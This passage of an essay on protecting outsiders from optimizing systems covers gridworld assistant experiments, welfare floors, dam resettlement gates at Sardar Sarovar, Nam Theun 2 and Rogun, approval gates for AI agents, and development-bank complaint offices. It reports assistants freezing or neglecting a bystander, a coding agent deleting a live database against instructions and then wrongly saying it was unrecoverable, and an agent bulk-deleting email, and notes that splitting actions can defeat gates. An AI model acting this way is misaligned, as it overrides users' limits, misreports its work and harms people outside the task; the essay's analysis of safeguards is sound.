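They proved that an assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses actions that benefit the user at her expense often enough. Suppose it takes ten more such actions than the reference assistant would, each reducing the bystander's power by at least 0.5. She loses at least 5 in total, so she ends up worse off if she gains less than 5 from everything else. The result doesn't require a conflict in every action, but it does require the assistant to keep resolving conflicts in the user's favour.

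For the experiments, they generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five board, 100 for each level of ability. A user and a bystander each tried to reach a goal square, which moved elsewhere whenever they got there. One type of assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment. The other inferred the user's goal and helped to reach it. Neither reward included the bystander. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which she was disempowered:

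| What the assistant could do | Assistant that increased the user's empowerment | Assistant that inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box on the board | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns | 27 | 96 |

The 27 and 96 per cent figures come from assistants with the same abilities but different objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The other assistant assumed she would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing her. The choice of objective mattered more as ability increased, though greater ability did not always make things worse. For the two weaker kinds of assistant, the difference between objectives could easily be due to chance.

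Some of the harm was neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because freeing her would not have helped the user. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal square and stayed there.

The percentages count layouts with any measurable loss, so they do not show how large the losses were. A random assistant is also an odd standard, since it might free a trapped bystander by accident. Empowerment also measures how precisely someone can control their surroundings, not how much that control matters, a weakness Amodei and colleagues had identified. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for only one bit. By the same measure, a family that can no longer choose whether to leave its valley loses at most one bit, and it could lose more by having fewer paths to the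 market.

In a preliminary test of a remedy, the assistant's reward added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. The new one increased her empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The original assistant disempowered the bystander far more often in these layouts than in the main experiment, so the two sets were probably not comparable.

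### Floors under people's welfare

A designer can also set a limit on how badly anyone may fare and let the system optimize within it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out what such a welfare floor does to the objective. Their model chooses the behaviour that maximises a weighted total of people's welfare, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …, subject to the condition that each person's welfare U_n is at least a floor b_n. If any behaviour satisfies all the floors, the best one also maximises:

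(w₁ + η₁)U₁ + (w₂ + η₂)U₂ + …

The extra weight η_n is zero for anyone above their floor and can be positive only for someone exactly on it. It comes from a standard step in constrained optimization, which multiplies each person's margin above the floor, U_n − b_n, by η_n and adds the result to the total. Collecting the terms in U_n gives the new weights and leaves the floors as constants that do not affect the choice. An outsider whose original weight was zero gains a positive weight when their floor constrains the optimizer's choice.

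In the dam example, a limit on the number of displaced people works the same way. Suppose planners can choose any height between the two dams, and both value and displacement rise linearly with height. The project then gains $2,222 in value for each additional person displaced. A limit of 1,000 people has the same effect as charging the project just over $2,222 per displaced person, but nobody has to calculate the charge.

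A fixed price and a limit can lead to different choices when circumstances change. If electricity becomes more valuable and the extra height is worth $200 million instead of $20 million, a fixed price of $3,000 per person no longer stops the higher dam. The limit still does, because the price it implies rises to $22,222 per person. The limit is also less sensitive to undercounting. At the original $20 million, a system using the fixed price switches to the higher dam if surveyors miss just over a quarter of the people. With a limit of 1,000 people, it switches only if they miss nine out of ten.

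Floors can also lower average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested them on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. The three other methods they tested, which had no floors, all left some people worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with those of the rest. These preferences were about a chatbot's answers, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much average welfare would fall if floors protected people's homes or livelihoods. The mathematics also assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of features that somebody has chosen to measure.

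A floor may be impossible to satisfy. If a city runs short of water without the dam and a valley loses its farms if the dam is built, every option could leave someone below the minimum. A floor also doesn't stop an optimizer from pushing people down to it. If outsiders otherwise have no weight in the objective, the optimizer will do this whenever it improves its score, and it gains nothing by leaving them better off than the minimum. Similarly, when displaced people are promised their old incomes, that minimum can become all they get.

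A floor can also miss small harms spread across many people. Two thousand cars on a residential street may disturb every family's sleep a little without pushing anyone below a minimum. A price suits these losses because they can add up to more than the drivers gain. For the loss of a home or a livelihood, a floor is safer, since a profitable enough project can pay any fixed price and go ahead. An objective can use both, with a floor to prevent ruin and a price on harms that leave people above it.

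### Whether an AI system can be made to care

The World Bank relied on staff to apply its weights for the poor. A designer who builds weights for outsiders into an AI system's reward does not have to, which is an advantage over a dam agency. But the system "cares" about outsiders only in the sense that a number in its objective changes what it does, and someone has to choose that number.

Whoever sets the weight on outsiders' interests usually works for the developer or the principal, who would be worse off if that weight were high. When Yang and colleagues included the bystander, the user lost out. A laundry company trying to cut costs will probably prefer an agent that gives no weight to the cleaners, unless the law or its customers object. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them. They add that ordinary training already sets weights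 implicitly, through the choice of people who rate a model's answers. Outsiders who are not among the raters have no direct influence on those weights. Including outsiders in the objective does not give them a say in it, so a minimum weight would have to come from someone the principal cannot overrule, such as a regulator.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also still applies to anything that a new term for outsiders omits. If the objective includes displaced people's incomes but not their ties to their neighbours, a planner can save money by scattering one village across ten cheap sites. The villagers' incomes would look acceptable, but they would have lost the neighbours they relied on for help. A broader measure reduces this danger but does not remove it, because some losses are hard to quantify.

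It is also uncertain how much of this research applies to the language-model agents that companies now use. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. A world with only 20 on–off switches has about a million states and a trillion pairs, and an agent with access to a company's email has no list of states to compare. It is not obvious what "doing nothing" means, either, for an agent that has been running the company's shifts for a year. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, using the scores of separate overseers instead of the agent's own abilities.

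Most developers instead rely on training and written rules. A reward shapes a model during training, but the model may behave differently in situations its training did not cover. Stating the outsiders' interest as a goal is not enough either. The teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment had such a goal and still missed many sick patients.

The gridworld percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real assistant harms bystanders. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because they depend on what the objective omits, not on the grid's layout. A direct test would train two copies of the same language-model agent, only one of them with a term for outsiders in its reward, and give both the laundry company's task. People who had not designed the reward would then find out what happened to the cleaners, the neighbours and the people who fish below the waste pipe,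 including losses that the reward did not measure.

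## Making the irreversible step wait

Until a reservoir fills, the families in the valley have leverage because the builder wants them to agree to leave. They can refuse to go, sue the government or bring reporters to the site. Once the water covers their fields, the builder no longer needs their agreement, and replacing the fields only costs it money. It is therefore safest to finish resettlement and have someone check it before letting the water rise.

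Waiting is expensive because an idle dam earns nothing. But a reservoir fills from the bottom, so the rule can apply in stages. Families at 90 metres need new land before the water reaches that height, while families at 130 metres can move years later. India had a rule of this kind for the Sardar Sarovar dam before the World Bank lent any money, but the water still reached people who had no land to move to.

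### The rule at Sardar Sarovar

The dam stands on the Narmada River in Gujarat, but most of the people it displaced lived upstream in Madhya Pradesh. In 1979 the tribunal that divided the river's water between the states also ruled that no land in Madhya Pradesh or Maharashtra could be flooded until the people there had received their compensation and the authorities had arranged their resettlement.

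In *Narmada Bachao Andolan versus Union of India and Ors*, the Supreme Court judge Sinha quotes the resettlement timetable. If a family's field was due to flood in July 2000, Gujarat had to warn the state concerned by January 1999 and have irrigated land and a house plot ready for the family by July 1999. The family had to leave by January 2000.

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend $300 million for the dam and its power station. According to the World Bank's *Project Completion Report* (1995), this was about 18 per cent of the project's cost. None of the money was for resettlement, though the legal agreements contained 16 clauses about it.

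The Bank's own evaluators later concluded that it had broken its guidelines by approving the project without an adequate resettlement plan. The Bank also let deadlines pass. According to the World Bank's *Memorandum to Executive Directors on the Sardar Sarovar Dam and Power Project* (1995), India owed it an environmental plan by December 1985 and then by 1989, but the plan arrived in August 1993, after the loan had ended.

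*Muddy Waters* (Wade, 2021) reconstructs the disputes inside the Bank from memos and interviews. Wade found that few people on either side had thought the 1985 conditions were more than cosmetic. When campaigners drew attention to the conditions, Bank staff adopted what they called an incremental strategy. They kept lending, pressed for improvements and treated each improvement as a reason to continue.

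Almost anything could count as an improvement. In Maharashtra, about 50 of nearly 3,000 eligible households had moved to a resettlement site, and officials had given identity cards to about 30 of them. A Bank mission called the cards a strong sign of progress. Scudder, who visited for the Bank in 1989, told its directors that only suspending payments would force better resettlement. The head of the agriculture unit in the Bank's Delhi office reversed Scudder's conclusions, arguing that he had looked at average performance rather than the "cutting edge".

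### The Morse Commission

Medha Patkar, who led the movement against the dam, began a fast to the death around the end of 1990, and the Bank agreed to an independent review to end the fast. Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, chaired the review, and the Canadian jurist Thomas Berger did much of the work. They obtained full access to the files, a separate budget and the right to publish without editing by the Bank. No member could work for the Bank afterwards.

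The commission published its findings in June 1992. Morse told reporters that the project had gone ahead without the data to assess people's needs, and that nobody had properly consulted those affected. Berger said that most of the 100,000 people behind the dam would not get the benefits the Bank's standards promised. He added that the 1985 plans had made no provision for people affected by the canals. These remarks are in the World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992).

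The authorities were building the dam and planning resettlement *pari passu* (side by side), an incremental strategy that Morse called "counterproductive". Contractors could pour concrete on schedule while surveys and land purchases fell behind. By the time a survey revealed a serious problem, the dam might be too far along to stop.

The commission wanted construction to halt while the missing studies were done, and it advised the Bank to "step back". But Morse also said that he was not recommending an end to payments. This was awkward because the payments were the Bank's main means of influencing construction, and the Bank's managers used the ambiguity.

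### Gujarat's reply

In August 1992, Gujarat's government replied in its *Comments on the Report of the Independent Review Session on Sardar Sarovar* that the commission had ignored progress already made. It counted about 5,000 recipients of land, who had received roughly 10,000 hectares in total. It also argued that there was plenty of time for the rest, because 21,057 of the 23,180 families affected in Madhya Pradesh would not have to move until 1997–98.

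The Government of Gujarat's *No Cancelling Tomorrow* (1992) adds that a complete plan drawn up so far ahead would be "notional", because people would not choose their plots years in advance. It also stresses the harm a delay would do. The project was meant to bring drinking water to 25 million people by 2025, and the state had spent 15 billion rupees on famine relief in the drought of 1985–87.

The point about early planning is reasonable, since a farmer cannot judge a field that the government has not bought yet. But if there really was plenty of time, a rule that held back the dam until resettlement was complete would not have delayed it, because such a rule causes delay only when resettlement falls behind. By Gujarat's own figures, about five-sixths of the families then counted still had no new land.

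Delay would have harmed people in drought areas, who were also outsiders to this dispute. But pausing work on the dam wall would not have delayed their drinking water by the full length of the pause, because Gujarat's water board was still preparing the scheme to deliver it.

### Six more months

A Bank mission visited India in July 1992, and its leader recommended suspending payments until India met the conditions, rather than giving it six more months. A suspension makes the builder lose money every day until it complies, while an extension costs it nothing before the deadline. No one on the mission wanted to cancel the loan, because they thought resettlement would get worse without the Bank.

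Senior managers chose the extension. They sent the directors a summary of the commission's findings. Morse and Berger called the summary misleading in a letter for the Independent Review (1992). Among other things, they objected that a timetable for moving people was not a plan for restoring their livelihoods.

On 23 October 1992, the directors voted on benchmarks that tied the pace of construction to resettlement. Countries with 42 per cent of the votes wanted a suspension. Britain's director asked whether the relevant authorities, meaning the state governments that controlled the land, had agreed to the benchmarks. India's director gave an unclear answer, and Ernest Stern, the managing director chairing the meeting, said yes. Britain then voted to continue, which decided the matter. According to Wade, critics had already pointed out that Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra were reluctant to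 meet the benchmarks and that the national government had little influence over either state.

The benchmarks led to some progress, and Wade judged that environmental planning advanced more in the six months after the commission's report than in the previous six years. But by August 1993 Madhya Pradesh had identified 1,892 of the 2,000 hectares it had to acquire for resettlement and had acquired none of those, so displaced families could not yet farm them.

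India asked the Bank to cancel the rest of the loan on 29 March 1993, two days before the deadline. Wade (2011) describes the loan as the first the Bank had ended over resettlement or the environment. Officials in Delhi gave different reasons for the request. The finance secretary, Montek Singh Ahluwalia, said that India did not want the project turned into an international political issue. An official in the water ministry told Down To Earth (1993) that India expected the Bank to stop paying even if India met every benchmark.

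If that official was right, the benchmarks had stopped working as an incentive, because a builder has a reason to meet a condition only if it expects to be allowed to proceed afterwards. The Bank was also under pressure from campaigners, who were lobbying the US Congress to withhold money from the Bank's fund for poor countries. Wade reports that the Bank's vice-president for South Asia told India to stop asking for payments or have the loan cancelled. The same campaign helped bring about the Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears complaints.

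The Bank also weakened its position by paying out its most attractive money first. That part was almost interest-free, and India had spent all of it by September 1992. The remaining $181.5 million was at close to commercial rates, so India could give it up at fairly little cost. A lender that wants to keep its influence should pay out its most attractive money last.

### The Supreme Court and the rising wall

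India continued without the Bank, but Patkar's movement persuaded the Supreme Court to halt construction in 1995. In October 2000 the court let the wall rise to 90 metres immediately. It could go higher only as resettlement kept pace, and a subgroup of the Narmada Control Authority had to approve each increase after consulting a grievance authority in each of the three states.

When the court gave this judgment, 18 of the 92 resettlement sites Madhya Pradesh needed were fully developed, and officials had not yet decided where to put 33 others. The years in which Gujarat had expected most of the state's families to move had passed, and the court had already held back the dam for five years. Either the extra time had not been enough or the state had not used it. The judges suspected that Madhya Pradesh lacked commitment, since Gujarat was paying for the resettlement and would get most of the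 dam's benefits apart from electricity.

By 2005 the dam wall stood at 110 metres, but 37 people from two villages affected at 95 to 100 metres were still in court asking for land. Madhya Pradesh's grievance authority had told the state to resettle those who were eligible, but only 10 of the 37 had received title to farmland. The state argued that some of them did not qualify because the reservoir would cover their fields for only part of the year. In 1999 it had told the same court that even a short flood could do serious harm and that it did not distinguish between temporary and permanent flooding.

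The authorities were supposed to resettle the villagers before raising the dam wall, but they raised it first. The court later ruled for the villagers. Because the wall was already up and nobody lowered it, the court could only order the authorities to catch up on resettlement.

The certificates were a large part of the problem. The Narmada Control Authority belonged to the governments building the dam, and it relied on the states' own reports of whom they had resettled. Three national ministers visited the valley in April 2006 and concluded that these reports bore little relation to conditions in the villages, but construction continued.

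India finished the dam in 2017, at a height of 138.68 metres. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had awarded 6 million rupees each to 681 families who were still owed land, and had ordered people to leave the valley by the end of July. The 1979 rule had promised these families land a year in advance, but the authorities were instead paying them cash at the last moment. In July 2024 a member of India's upper house was still asking at what level the government would hold the water until it had resettled everyone (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

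The rule still helped the villagers. It gave them grounds to sue, and the court's halt delayed the flooding by years. The families who went to Gujarat did comparatively well in Aiyar and Kaushal's survey. But the rule helped most where people could find a lawyer, and it left them to prove that the government had broken it.

### Nam Theun 2

The Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos, which sells most of its electricity to Thailand, had a different kind of check. Its reservoir began to fill in 2008, and more than 6,000 people moved to new villages on the Nakai plateau. Under its contract with the Lao government, the private developer's resettlement work would end when it met a set of targets, including one for household income, rather than on a fixed date. An independent panel of experts, including Scudder, had a say in whether it had met them.

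The developer's duties were due to end in 2015, and its surveys already put most households above the income target. But the outside panel was not satisfied that their livelihoods would last, and it kept the developer working for another two years, which is rare for a dam project.

Critics doubt that two years was enough. The soil on the plateau was poor, and some of the villagers' income came from illegally cut timber or from fishing in the new reservoir. Catches in new reservoirs often fall after the first years. The dam also sends its water into another river, the Xe Bang Fai. Tens of thousands of people along that river faced changed flows and damaged fisheries, and they had weaker protection than the resettled villagers. Scudder himself came to see the project as evidence that large dams are too complex and destructive to be worth building.

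The gate also came after the valley had been flooded, so the panel could delay the developer's departure but could not give anyone back their old fields. The gate had some force because the developer still needed the contract that let it sell electricity for 25 years. A construction company that expected to be paid and leave would have had much less to lose.

### Rogun

The Rogun dam in Tajikistan is a current test of paying in stages. Its reservoir is due to fill over many years as the wall rises, and more than 40,000 people will have to move in stages. The World Bank approved a second grant of $300 million in 2026, after a first of $350 million. The new money covers construction, equipment, resettlement and help with livelihoods, according to International Water Power's *World Bank approves second financing phase for Rogun hydropower project* (2026). This improves on Sardar Sarovar, where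 the loan paid for construction and left resettlement to the borrower.

Staged payments give a lender several chances to stop funding a project, but they help only if the lender is prepared to use them. The two grants cover roughly a tenth of the cost of finishing the dam, a smaller share than the Bank had at Sardar Sarovar. If the Bank stopped paying, Tajikistan might find the money elsewhere, as India did. But the Bank leads a group of lenders to the project, and if they all stopped together, the money would be much harder to replace.

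The case against stopping is also strong. Rogun should produce 14,400 gigawatt-hours a year, about 60 per cent of Tajikistan's present output, in a country where electricity runs short every winter. The government has promised to spend a share of the revenue on vulnerable people but, as is usual with such promises, the revenue arrives after the flood. It would be safer to allow each rise in the water level only after the government has published a list of the families below the new level, showing who has land, a house and an income, and someone outside the government has checked a sample.

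### What makes a gate hold

These are the main gates that the two finished dams had:

| Gate | What had to be true | Who judged it | What failure cost the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank benchmarks, 1992–93 | Surveys, plans and land in place by 31 March | The Bank, largely on India's evidence | The unspent part of the loan |
| Supreme Court order, 2000 | Resettlement in step with each rise | An authority of the governments building the dam | Delay, if villagers could prove it in court |
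| Nam Theun 2 contract | Resettlement targets met | The government, with an independent panel | Two more years of work |

A gate needs a condition that an outsider could check. The World Bank listed "defining when R&R has been completed" (resettlement and rehabilitation) among the project's difficulties, and until that is defined, officials can count identity cards as proof of completion. "Every family below 100 metres holds title to two irrigated hectares and has harvested a crop there" is much harder to fake. It is also easy to test, because if 5 per cent of families have no land, a random sample of 100 families has less than a 1 per cent chance of missing all of them.

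The certifier must not benefit from giving approval. Morse's rules on money, access, publication and later jobs are a good model, but his commission could only advise, and the Bank overruled it within months. The panel at Nam Theun 2 had more effect, although its findings were less dramatic, because the contract attached consequences to its opinion.

A false certificate must also cost the builder more, on average, than it earns. Suppose flooding a valley a year early is worth $50 million to the builder, and outsiders discover one false certificate in five. The penalty must then exceed $250 million to make lying unprofitable. If they discover half, it only has to exceed $100 million. Better inspection therefore allows a smaller penalty, which matters because courts rarely impose huge penalties on governments. A lender could instead hold the builder's money from the start and release it family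 by family, so nobody has to sue to collect it.

### Gates for AI agents

Some AI developers already ask their agents to pause. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's agent to get the user's confirmation before making a purchase. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the moment before a potentially destructive action is when stopping to ask a human is most likely to be worth the delay.

A technical block is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to pause. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database of business contacts during a freeze on changes, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program could not reach the live records.

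In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described an agent that began deleting her email in bulk. She had told it to ask first, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its record of a long session. Any rule that exists only in an agent's working text can be lost this way. The email service could have enforced the rule by refusing bulk deletions without separate approval, even after the agent lost the instruction.

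Both of these incidents mainly threatened the user. Outsiders face a further problem because the person who clicks "approve" is usually the one who gains. If the laundry's agent drafts a notice cancelling the cleaners' contract and asks the finance director to confirm it, the cleaners are no safer than villagers whose resettlement the dam's builder certified. A better gate would still let the finance director cancel the contract, but would hold the notice until the cleaning agency had confirmed that the workers knew about it and would be paid for their notice period.

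Agents act too fast and too often for a person to check every action, but only actions that are hard to undo and would harm outsiders if wrong need to wait. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 67 hours, and anyone asked to do it would soon approve everything without reading. Most actions, though, are easy to undo or affect nobody else. If 1 per cent need checking, that leaves 20, which take 40 minutes. Someone still has to sort the actions correctly, and it would be unwise to leave that to the agent whose work the checks slow down. The company can do most of the sorting in advance through permissions, as it would when listing the people each permission might affect.

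Software designers can also often make a step reversible, an option dam builders lack. Deleted files can stay in a recoverable folder for 30 days. A cancellation can take effect after two weeks unless someone objects, and a payment can wait overnight. These measures give outsiders time to respond while the agent continues its other work. But disclosing private information needs a check beforehand, because nobody can take back a worker's medical details once a colleague has read them.

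Splitting a large step into small ones can defeat any of these gates. Each extra five metres of concrete looked modest, and an agent that cuts one cleaner's shift a day may never trigger a rule about dismissing 20 people. The gate should count the total effect over weeks, not just the latest action.

Pausing can also be dangerous. An agent that runs a dam's floodgates during a storm cannot wait until morning for approval. For work like that, people have to agree beforehand on what the agent may do in an emergency, and the approval step should come when they give it the controls.

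## Complaints, independent investigation and repair

Once a reservoir has covered a village, it is too late to protect the people who lived there, and they can only ask someone to repair the harm. Many development banks have an accountability mechanism, an office independent of the bank's management that handles complaints from people harmed by the bank's projects. These offices can show that a bank broke its own rules, but they seldom bring about a remedy, meaning action that repairs the harm rather than a finding or promise about it. People harmed by an AI system rarely have such an office, and they may not know whose system harmed them.

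### How the Inspection Panel works

The World Bank set up the first of these offices, the Inspection Panel, in 1993, the year after the Morse Commission reported on Sardar Sarovar. The Panel has three members of different nationalities, who each serve one five-year term. The Bank bars them from working for it afterwards to keep them independent.

Under rules adopted in March 2025, any two people in the borrowing country can complain together if a World Bank project has harmed them or is likely to (World Bank, 2025). They must first have raised the problem with Bank staff and found the answer inadequate. For projects approved since September 2020, they can complain until 15 months after the loan's closing date. This deadline works better for harm that appears at once, such as the loss of a house, than for a slow decline like the one at Nangbeto in Togo, where harvests shrank years after people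 moved.

Bank management has 21 working days to respond to a complaint, and the Panel then has another 21 to decide whether to recommend an investigation. The Bank's board, which represents its member governments, has to authorise the investigation. The board may check only technical points, such as whether the complaint arrived in time, and may not refuse because it thinks the complaint is weak. Even then, the Panel has to wait while a separate office, the Dispute Resolution Service, offers mediation to the complainants and the borrowing government. If they reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case without deciding whether the Bank broke its rules. If they don't, the Panel can begin investigating, but it needs the government's consent to visit the country.

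The Panel can find that the Bank seriously violated its own policies and that this caused some or all of the harm. It does not investigate the government that built the dam (Inspection Panel, *Operating Procedures*, 2025). If officials stole the compensation money even though the Bank had supervised them properly, the Panel would have to report that the Bank had not caused the loss, and could not analyse what had.

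The Panel measures harm against what would have happened without the project. A broken promise of higher income is therefore not enough to give a family a case, but the family may have one if it would have prospered by staying.

The Panel cannot order anyone to pay compensation, return land or stop building, and it has no mandate to recommend what should happen next. After it reports, the Bank managers whose work it has just criticised have six weeks to propose an action plan, which the board must approve. The managers must consult the complainants, and the Panel may tell the board whether they did so properly, but it may not normally comment on the rest of the plan. Any step that needs the borrowing government's help also needs its agreement.

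### Why so few people complain

According to Bradlow's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries by May 2026. That is fewer than six a year. One complaint can represent thousands of people, so the count is a poor measure of how many were harmed. But it is very small compared with the number of people displaced by Bank projects, which ICIJ's journalists estimated at 3.4 million in a single decade.

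In September 2025 the World Bank Group's boards engaged a task force to advise on merging its complaint offices. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) describes the obstacles complainants face. The underlying problem is that affected people may not know that the Bank is paying for the project. Villagers see the power company's lorries and an official with a list, but not the loan agreement between a ministry and the Bank. Borrowers also don't have to tell anyone that the Panel exists.

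People who do learn about the Bank's role face further obstacles. Many have limited literacy or no computer, and they have to choose between several complaint offices with similar names. An online search for how to complain about a World Bank project can give different results depending on the wording. Rivers also cross borders, but the rules require complainants to be in the borrowing country. When the Panel recently accepted a cross-border complaint, Bank management challenged the decision.

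The Panel regards itself as a last resort and worried that easier rules could flood it with complaints. The World Bank Group Task Force disagreed, because Bank management's own grievance service already handles hundreds of complaints a year, which suggested that many people were willing to deal with management directly. Money doesn't seem to limit the Panel's work either. In the 2026 financial year it had 10 open cases and a budget of $5.36 million, and in some recent years it did not spend its whole budget. The African Development Bank's mechanism had 24 open cases, half of them in monitoring, and a budget of $0.9 million. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because cases differ in difficulty and travel costs.

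The task force recommended a single web page for complaints about all the Group's projects. This would mainly help people who have internet access and already know that the Bank is involved. The task force accepted that most potential complainants may have no computer, and wanted the Bank to do more to inform communities through its project standards. The simplest way would be to print the lender's name and the complaint office's telephone number on the paper each household receives when census takers register it.

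The task force judged that the existing offices were working effectively overall. It based this mainly on interviews and nine sampled cases. The people in those cases had necessarily found a complaint office and met its entry rules, so the sample is better evidence of how the offices treat complainants than of how well they reach everyone else.

### How often complaints lead to repair

Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction* (2025) appears to be the first systematic attempt to measure what complaints achieve. Researchers reviewed the public records of all 2,270 complaints that 16 mechanisms had received by the end of 2022, looking for commitments, meaning explicit promises by a bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent harm. They also interviewed people involved in 25 of the complaints.

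Only 15 per cent of closed complaints had led to any identifiable commitment, and 10 per cent to one reported as completed. Of the complaints that a mechanism had accepted as eligible, 46 per cent led to a commitment. The study gives conflicting figures for the share with a completed commitment, 31 per cent in its summary and 43 per cent in its findings, but on either figure most accepted complaints produced no recorded repair.

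Most failures happened early. Once a mechanism had completed an investigation or a mediation, the chance of at least one commitment was over 80 per cent. Help from a civil society organisation was the factor most clearly associated with success. Only 13.5 per cent of closed complaints had confirmed support from one, but they made up 42 per cent of those that led to commitments. Complaints with confirmed support were therefore between four and five times as likely to produce a commitment as the rest.

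| | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints accepted as eligible | 26% | 65–79%, depending on who helped |
| Commitments per complaint | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Completed commitments per complaint | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Share of commitments completed | 48% | 53% |

The averages must cover only complaints that led to commitments, since most led to none. Complainants who had support were much more likely to have their complaints accepted and received more commitments, but the share of commitments kept was about the same with or without support.

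Accountability Counsel is an advocacy group that supports complainants, so it has an interest in finding that such help matters. Organisations may also choose the most serious and best-documented cases, which would have done better even without help. Still, help probably matters when complainants have to show a bank in another country that it broke its own policies.

The overall rate of 15 per cent is too low as a measure of everything that complaints achieve, because the researchers did not count problems that people settled outside the formal process. The Inspection Panel closes about as many complaints that way as through the formal process. The overall rate of 10 per cent may be too high, because the reports of completed commitments often came from the banks themselves.

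Even a completed commitment may not remedy the harm. The researchers found 109 completed commitments to change a bank's own procedures, the most common kind, compared with 35 to pay cash, 8 to provide land and 5 to provide housing. A better procedure may protect people affected by later projects, which some complainants said they wanted, but it doesn't replace lost land. Among all commitments, completed or not, mediation produced 50 of the 69 to pay cash, while investigations produced 169 of the 176 to change procedures. Someone who needs money soon may therefore do better in mediation, even though an agreement at the World Bank ends the investigation.

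At the Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya, Bank management and residents disagreed about whether the promised repairs were complete. The Inspection Panel had confirmed that the resettlement of Maasai families was deficient, and mediation followed. Management later reported that it had completed every action, including five more houses for families the first plan had missed. Residents told the researchers that 14 families had needed resettling and that the houses were inadequate. The Panel had no power at that time to check whether the actions had been completed. Since 2020 it has been able to verify some action plans, if the board agrees.

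A lender can also leave before anyone has repaired the harm. At the Reventazón hydropower project in Costa Rica, the complaint office of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the Bank's private-sector arm, judged the IFC's response to its findings unsatisfactory. The office closed the case anyway because the IFC no longer had any money in the company and had not committed to any further action.

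Complaining can also be dangerous. Interviewees in 21 of the 25 cases described retaliation, violence or threats. These cases were not a random sample, and the researchers avoided some of the most traumatic ones, so the true rate could be higher or lower. But lenders can help stop threats. At the Bujagali dam in Uganda, a strongly worded letter from the World Bank to its client immediately stopped the intimidation.

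### One complaint office instead of three

On 8 June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge its three complaint offices. The Inspection Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service handle complaints about loans to governments, while the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) handles complaints about projects that the Group supports through private companies. The merger is meant to make complaining simpler and clearer and to reduce fragmentation across the Group (World Bank Group, *Move Creates One Integrated WBG Independent Accountability Mechanism*, 2026). A single director general will lead the new office and report directly to the boards. The old offices will continue under their existing rules until the new one is ready.

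Some of the best arguments for merging complaint offices come from dam projects. When people complained about the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, two offices from the World Bank Group and one from the African Development Bank had to run the mediation together. Coordinating them took a lot of effort because each had its own requirements. For a hydropower project in Bhutan with both public and private finance, the board had to make a special decision about which office would hear complaints and how long people would have to file them.

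Critics doubted that merging the offices would solve the main problems. Stephanie Amoako, Accountability Counsel's policy director, pointed out in the organization's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* that the task force had found that the existing offices generally worked well, and asked whether integration would "actually improve outcomes". The Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian group, made a similar objection in its *Recommendations on the draft report on the potential integration* (2026), which describes the task force's draft as largely about administration.

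Bradlow and his co-author David Hunter, law professors who campaigned to set up the Panel, had proposed two offices instead, one for investigations and one for mediation. They wanted a three-member panel to keep leading investigations, because a panel can resist pressure from management better than one person can. The boards chose a single head. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the boards published the task force's final report only after the vote and had not yet written the new office's rules. More than 50 organisations asked for a part in choosing the new office's head, which the CAO's policy already guaranteed in choosing the CAO's head.

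The new office's rules will matter more to displaced people than the number of offices. The CAO accepts complaints more easily than the Panel, recommends repairs and monitors whether anyone carries them out. If the new office does the same for loans to governments, people affected by public dams will be much better protected. If it adopts the Panel's narrower powers for every project, people affected by private dams will lose some protection. The Bank has promised "non-regression", meaning the new rules will be no weaker than the old ones, but it could keep the Panel's present limits for public projects without breaking that promise. Merging the offices also won't help villagers find out who financed a dam.

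### Reparations decades later

People displaced before 1993 had no Inspection Panel to complain to, and some have sought reparations for most of their lives. Guatemala's Chixoy reservoir filled in 1983, after the killings of Maya Achi villagers who had refused to leave. In 2004 survivors occupied the dam site, and the government agreed to talks. By 2010 the two sides had a plan worth about $154 million for 33 communities, but the government did not carry it out.

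In January 2014 the US Congress made part of its military aid to Guatemala conditional on progress with the plan. It also told the US representatives at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which had both lent money for the dam, to report on what those banks were doing to help. That November, Guatemala's president apologised and signed the plan into effect, 31 years after the flood. The government was to pay over 15 years, so the last payment, if on time, would come about 46 years after the flood.

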